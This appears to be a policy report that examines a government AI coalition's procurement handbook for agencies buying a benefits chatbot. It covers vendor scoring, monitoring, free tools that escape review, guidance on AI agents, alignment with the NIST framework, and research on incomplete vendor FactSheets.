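Each category includes a question that the vendor must answer in plain language. The introduction mentions a scale of 0 to 5, but the scoring guide runs from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). A vendor scores 1 for performance if it doesn't explain its metrics, or if its system performs poorly and it can't justify the poor performance.

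The coalition lets each agency decide how to combine the scores. Simply adding them would be a mistake. A vendor that scores 1 for performance and 5 in the other nine categories gets 46 points out of 50, while a vendor that scores 4 in every category gets only 40. The county could then buy a well-documented chatbot with no good evidence that its answers are right.

Counting the performance category three times would only bring the two vendors to a tie, at 48 out of 60. A minimum score works better. The handbook already tells agencies to set minimum requirements before bidding starts, and the county could add a rule disqualifying any vendor that scores below 3 for performance.

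The handbook also suggests questions for particular uses. Its questions for translation systems would help with the Spanish version of the chatbot, since they cover accuracy in each language and how the system handles idioms and local slang.

### Public engagement and approval

Step 4 applies to systems that present a significant potential risk or are of particular public interest, and the chatbot qualifies because of its high rating. The chief AI officer must then meet people in person, especially those who can't easily comment online because of language or internet access. That could mean holding sessions in Spanish at a food bank, where people try the chatbot and staff watch what goes wrong.

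The handbook lists many formats, from focus groups to kiosks in libraries, but sets no minimum number of meetings or participants. The coalition has a separate guide with templates and tools, which Young, Buehler and colleagues introduced in *Taking IT to the streets; Announcing the Community Engagement Handbook for AI*.

Residents' comments go into the Data Usage Protocol, the written rule on how staff may use the system. The protocol suits comments such as "don't keep my questions for years" much better than "don't buy this", because it governs a system that the agency intends to use. Residents who oppose the chatbot altogether would do better to approach the council, if the review reaches it.

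The 2024 manual named the chief AI officer and the cybersecurity office as reviewers for the decision at step 5. The 2025 version still does so in its summary of the steps, but its detailed instructions name "other IT divisions" instead of the cybersecurity office, so an agency should decide which it wants.

### Launch and monitoring

According to a note in the 2024 manual, a Data Usage Protocol covers authorised and prohibited uses, data collection, and how long the agency keeps the data. The county's protocol might forbid the chatbot to request Social Security numbers and bar staff from searching conversations for signs of fraud. The 2025 handbook requires a protocol for higher-risk projects in one passage and makes it optional in another. The county should require one because residents will probably tell the chatbot about their health and money.

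The agency then adds the approved proposal, the impact assessment form and the FactSheet to a public online inventory of its AI systems. Inventories are now common in state government. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report by the association of state chief information officers, reported that 84% of states were documenting their uses of AI in 2025, though some of those records may not be public.

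The written monitoring requirements are weaker than they were in 2024. Under the earlier manual, a Data Usage Protocol "requires" an annual usage report, typically one or two pages long, with performance figures and future plans. Under the 2025 handbook, the protocol "may require" a report, at whatever interval the agency chooses. The summary of the steps still refers to annual metrics, but a department with little time could reasonably read the detailed instructions as permission to skip the report.

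In other respects the 2025 version is stricter. Annual reports go into the public inventory, and they may include feedback on the system's performance. The vendor should also submit a new FactSheet when an update materially changes the information in it. This is important for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, because a change to ChatGPT by OpenAI could alter the answers about food assistance. But the vendor decides which changes are material, so the county could protect itself by repeating its 200 test questions every few months, whether or not the vendor reports a change.

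### Tools that bypass the purchasing office

The most serious objection to the AI Review is that it can miss free tools. In the handbook, a review begins when a department submits a procurement request or a vendor updates a product, so an employee can open a free chatbot account without triggering one.

Johnson and colleagues documented this problem early. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchasing or governance in seven US cities, and read the cities' policies and contract templates. Employees could often buy tools below a certain price with a government purchasing card, without a competitive process or negotiated contract. Donated tools and free services could also escape the usual checks. In one city, the IT department often learned of cheap purchases only after they were made, while another city required a central review even for donations.

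The researchers concluded that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal bidding. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish that proportion, and the sample leaned towards large cities that the team reached through personal contacts. The interviews also took place while the coalition was releasing its first templates, so they can't show how well the current handbook works. They do explain why the problem exists. Price thresholds concentrate scrutiny on the most expensive purchases, so a free AI tool can receive little scrutiny even though it can do more damage than expensive office equipment.

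Two other findings apply to the county's chatbot. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give false information, which filling out the impact assessment form would have brought up. The other finding is that reviews helped only when the reviewer could reject a purchase. An IT director whose city council had made reviews mandatory turned down a vendor that called its performance data proprietary. Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even when vendors didn't meet the city's standards.

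More recent evidence suggests that the gap remains. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) drew on conversations with over fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. They described agencies getting AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software they already had. Central IT offices were also buying licences for whole governments and leaving each agency to decide how to use them. Reviewers could approve such a licence without considering that an agency might use it for a benefits chatbot. The conversations don't measure how often US agencies miss a tool, but the pattern fits the earlier interviews.

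The coalition's own training could add to the problem. Its August 2025 slides promote a course in which staff with no AI experience build their own AI assistants. A caseworker who took it could then build the county's chatbot with an existing licence, without filing a procurement request.

The model policy partly closes this gap, because its duty to conduct an AI Review also covers systems that the agency builds or runs. The City of San José's own policy applies the duty to configuring, developing and using AI as well as buying it. An agency should copy that wording into the handbook's first step, so that staff who read only the instructions know that free tools and tools built in-house also need review. The process will still depend on staff to request reviews. Quick answers for low-risk tools would encourage them to do so, and one reviewer told Johnson and colleagues that low-risk requests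 could get approval by the next day.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The county's chatbot would become one if an upgrade let it fill in and submit residents' applications. The handbook doesn't mention agents, but much of the AI Review would still apply. The upgrade would be a new version of the product, which can trigger a fresh review, and the rule for unclear cases would put the chatbot in the high tier.

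The method is less helpful about what to examine. The type-of-output factor compares forecasts with decisions, while the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines agents more by what they do than by what they produce. An agent that submits a form with the wrong income has made neither a forecast nor a decision about benefits, but the resident may have to answer for the error. The impact assessment form has a question about autonomy, with four options from recommendations only to no human intervention, but no question about which records the system can change or which accounts it can use. Staff could also connect an agent to a new database without buying anything or receiving an update from the vendor, so neither of the handbook's triggers would apply.

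Other bodies have published guidance that could fill these gaps. The Canadian guide recommends considering agents only when the intended outcomes, the limits on decisions and the person accountable are clear, and when the agency can test, monitor and manage the risks. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* keeps the government's existing AI standard and adds requirements for agents, including that a named person be accountable for their decisions. The coalition could add to its handbook in the same way. For US state and local agencies, the closest match is the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, which Levinson reported on in September in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* (2026). It covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability, and can help agencies that run cash assistance decide where human review is still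 essential.

The coalition's August 2025 list of resources includes nothing on agents, and it is unclear whether the coalition has published guidance on them since. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). They recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and introducing them gradually (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*). A county that followed this advice would start with a lower-risk task than benefit applications, such as booking office appointments, which is close to one of the handbook's low-risk examples.

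## How far the documents follow NIST, and what vendors disclose

### San José's grades for its own practice

Before it had an AI policy, the City of San José compared its handling of AI with the NIST framework in a written review. The review is undated, but it must fall between January 2023, when NIST published the framework, and June 2024, when the policy it recommends took effect. It mentions a strategic plan for 2023–24 and possible budget requests for 2024–25, so it probably dates from the second half of 2023 or early 2024, around the time the city founded the coalition.

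City staff graded their own city on all 72 subcategories. A 1 meant that the city had done nothing yet, a 2 that work was at an early stage, a 3 that the practice was fully established, and a 4 that the city was also constantly improving it. The averages were 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure, or about 2.2 across all the subcategories. Because the city reported only averages, a 2.3 could mean that most practices were at an early stage or that some were fully established and others hadn't been started.

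San José attributed its low Measure score partly to the framework, because many Measure subcategories concern the technical development of AI models and the city bought most of its systems. This explanation is only partly fair, since a city can count how many plates a licence plate reader gets wrong even if it can't control how the vendor trained it.

San José did count evaluation among the four gaps it found:

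- a formal AI policy that sets out roles, executive sponsorship, principles and a purpose
- AI education for staff across departments
- formal ways for the people who use a system to report concerns
- procedures for evaluating systems in use and for retiring them

The evaluation gap included robustness tests (whether a system copes with unusual inputs), stress tests, error recording, and checks for drift, a change in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data. The city planned to look for an outside partner to help with evaluation.

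San José called the NIST framework a great tool but found the exercise "overly tedious and time-consuming". Some subcategories were so similar that staff gave them virtually the same grade and comments, and others were so long and abstract that only a very mature program could satisfy them. The city asked for a shorter list that staff could use every day. San José has nearly a million residents and already had an official in charge of AI governance and a working group, so a small town would probably find the full list even harder.

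### Matching the templates to the four functions

By the time of the review, San José was already checking all technology purchases, rating the risk of proposals and requiring impact assessments for the riskier ones. It also wrote Data Usage Protocols, kept a public register of AI systems and monitored the high-risk ones. These steps cover most of the coalition's AI Review. The city described the NIST framework as a supplementary tool to "sanity check" this process. The core of the handbook therefore seems to come from San José's own practice, and the framework helped the city see what was missing.

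The handbook doesn't assign its steps to NIST's functions, so the matching below is an interpretation, and some items could go under more than one function.

| Function | What the templates provide | What they leave to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Roles, principles, an annual compliance check, an AI inventory and a rule for retiring systems | How much risk to accept |
| Map | The department's proposal, the impact assessment form and public engagement | How likely each harm is |
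| Measure | Questions for vendors, and performance figures in usage reports if the agency requires them | Test methods, pass marks and who does the testing |
| Manage | Approval or rejection, the Data Usage Protocol, user training and the incident response plan | How often to repeat the review |

The templates fill most of the first gap that San José found, because the model policy gives an agency a set of roles and principles. To raise concerns, employees must report harm, and each department's AI lead passes the department's concerns to the chief AI officer. The templates only partly cover education, since the handbook requires training for the users of an approved system, often from the vendor, but leaves general AI education to the agency.

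Evaluation remains the weakest part. The policy's sunset rule covers retiring systems, and the incident response plan covers serious errors. The GovAI Coalition supplies questions for bidders about robustness and stress testing, such as how the system handles outliers, what conditions the vendor has tested it under and where it performs poorly. None of the questions mentions drift; the closest is how the vendor monitors the tool for problems. An annual usage report could reveal falling accuracy, but it is optional.

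### Where the risk rating comes from

An agency that adopts the handbook also adopts its statement that the agency "aligns its approach to risk" with the NIST framework. In support, the coalition points to NIST's traits of trustworthy AI and to privacy principles such as collecting no more data than necessary. The handbook doesn't mention the framework's four functions or cite any of its subcategories. Because the framework is voluntary, an agency with almost any sensible review process could claim to align with it. To give the claim more substance, an agency could publish a short self-assessment, as San José did, limited to the subcategories that matter most to it.

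Although the framework lacks an exact rating method, NIST's companion guide, the AI RMF Playbook, does suggest one. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook, describes a typical approach in which an organisation combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

The organisation then places the score on a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green.

The coalition's two factors are the inability to opt out and the severity of harm. A footnote in the handbook credits these partly to a risk matrix in *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group. NIST's Playbook also mentions opting out, but as something an organisation should make possible. The handbook's checklist for recognising AI draws on a purchasing guide for schools by the EdTech Equity Project.

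The main thing missing from the coalition's two factors is likelihood. Suppose two benefits chatbots have the same purpose, staff oversight and alternative phone line, but one answers wrongly once in 20 questions and the other once in 2,000. The first is 100 times as risky under NIST's formula, but both would get the same rating under the coalition's method. The accuracy tiers depend only on whether the agency knows the figures, so a chatbot with well-documented poor accuracy would pass.

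It is practical to leave likelihood out at first because the rating comes before anyone at the agency has tested the system, so any estimate would be little better than a guess. The agency could add a second rating once it has test results. If caseworkers asked a chatbot 200 representative questions and it got 10 wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, or roughly 500 wrong answers a year if the chatbot handled 10,000 questions. That estimate would be much more useful than the word "high" to a council deciding whether to approve the chatbot.

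### NIST's revision and the new federal vocabulary

NIST doesn't seem to have published its revision of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by early December 2026, and it plans to update the Playbook only after the framework. An agency that adopts the coalition's templates now is therefore still aligning itself with the 2023 text.

NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to the main web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile describes the risks particular to generative AI and proposes ways to manage them. The 2025 handbook doesn't cite it, even though one of the handbook's examples is a chatbot that uses ChatGPT. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure that could eventually help agencies that run water or power systems.

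NIST's August 2026 draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, bears more directly on the evaluation gap. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations instead of relying on a standard test. NIST accepted comments until 6 October. If the final version is simple enough for a small agency, the coalition could use it to write the testing instructions that its handbook lacks.

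NIST's new vocabulary may also confuse staff looking for its guidance. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in their official communications. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST last changed the day after the order, uses the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

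The order doesn't require agencies outside the federal government to change their policies. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it doesn't change existing laws or contracts and, for now, gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as AI in the federal statute, the definition that the model policy also uses. But the order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation on a new definition and possible changes to existing references to AI. If Congress changed the statutory definition, an agency policy that cites the statute, rather than copying the old definition, could cover different systems.

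### What vendors put in the AI FactSheet

Measurement was San José's weakest function. Under the handbook, agencies get most of their evidence from vendors through the AI FactSheet. The coalition expects the form to cover training and testing data, performance, bias, and the conditions under which a system works well or badly. Vendors answer its 23 open questions in text boxes, at any length.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the coalition's vendor FactSheets work. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the consultancy TechBetter, interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each form separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy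 & Technology, a nonprofit, which rates disclosure from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive).

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39 forms, 16 received the top score on intended use and its limits. Only seven received the top score on training data, while 10 received the middle score and 22 the lowest. In one poor answer, a vendor said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but didn't specify what they showed. The vendor of a chatbot for residents got the middle score for disclosing that its training data came from public government webpages, though it didn't say whether the pages were current or which governments they came from.

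The answers on performance were less useful to a buyer. In 21 forms the vendor gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric. Other vendors reported a single figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but didn't describe the test. None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't repeat them or compare two products on the same questions. Some vendors described business benefits instead. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

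The handbook's guide for scoring bids has no clear score for a vendor that explains its metric well but leaves out the result, which is close to what many of these vendors did. An agency should add a line to the guide that gives such an answer the lowest score.

The rubric wasn't designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which questions corresponded to which part of it, and another team might have scored some forms differently. But it takes little judgement to tell that performance results are missing, because a form either contains a number or doesn't. Vendors that join the coalition are probably more open than average, so other companies' forms could contain less information.

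### Why vendors withhold detail

Several vendors were afraid that competitors would see what they disclosed, because they assumed that anything they wrote to a government could become public through a records request. They regarded details such as their prompts and their methods for adapting a model as their main advantage. Small companies without much legal support were especially worried.

The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a public, searchable registry, and the handbook instructs agencies to publish the forms for approved systems. Publication helps residents and other buyers, but it also encourages vendors to treat the form as an advertisement. One vendor told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

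Other vendors didn't have the information. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's GPT-4 can't describe training data that OpenAI hasn't disclosed to it. Some vendors suggested adding standard options to the form for widely used models, which would save time and clarify which company was responsible for what. These options wouldn't excuse a vendor from reporting performance results, because it can test its own finished product without knowing how another company trained the underlying model.

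Agencies don't always ask for detail either. Some officials wanted information about training data and bias, but one finance specialist cared only whether the product solved the problem. Both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed technical answer. The coalition did little to make up for this, because its internal reviews mostly checked whether a form was complete and left each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

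### Using the form to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation, because it gives agencies and vendors a shared vocabulary and shows the agency what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An agency could then ask who the reviewers are, what they look for and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one city recalled that a vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap.

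It is plausible that later conversations with vendors produce the figures missing from the forms, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the forms are incomplete. It rests mainly on what participants told the researchers, who didn't follow purchases to check. Vendors have more reason to answer follow-up questions before they win a contract than afterwards, so an agency should finish these conversations before it signs.

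The researchers recommend that agencies combine the form with independent audits, trial runs in a controlled setting, or their own tests. They advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheets alone, and suggest that it help governments share their experiences as buyers. The coalition is particularly well suited to helping with this. If one county tested a benefits chatbot and shared the questions and results, other members could repeat the test with much less work, and the vendor would face the same questions from many buyers.

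The researchers volunteered in the coalition throughout the project, regularly attended its meetings, partnered with its leaders and presented early findings at one of its summits. These ties gave them access to vendors who might not have spoken to outsiders, but could also have made them more sympathetic to the FactSheet. Because the scores are critical, any sympathy probably affected the researchers' interpretation more than the scores themselves.

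It is unclear whether the coalition has changed the form or how it checks submissions since the study appeared in April 2026. An agency can already require every vendor to state its test results, the number and source of the test cases, and the date of the test, and treat the FactSheet as incomplete until it includes all of them.
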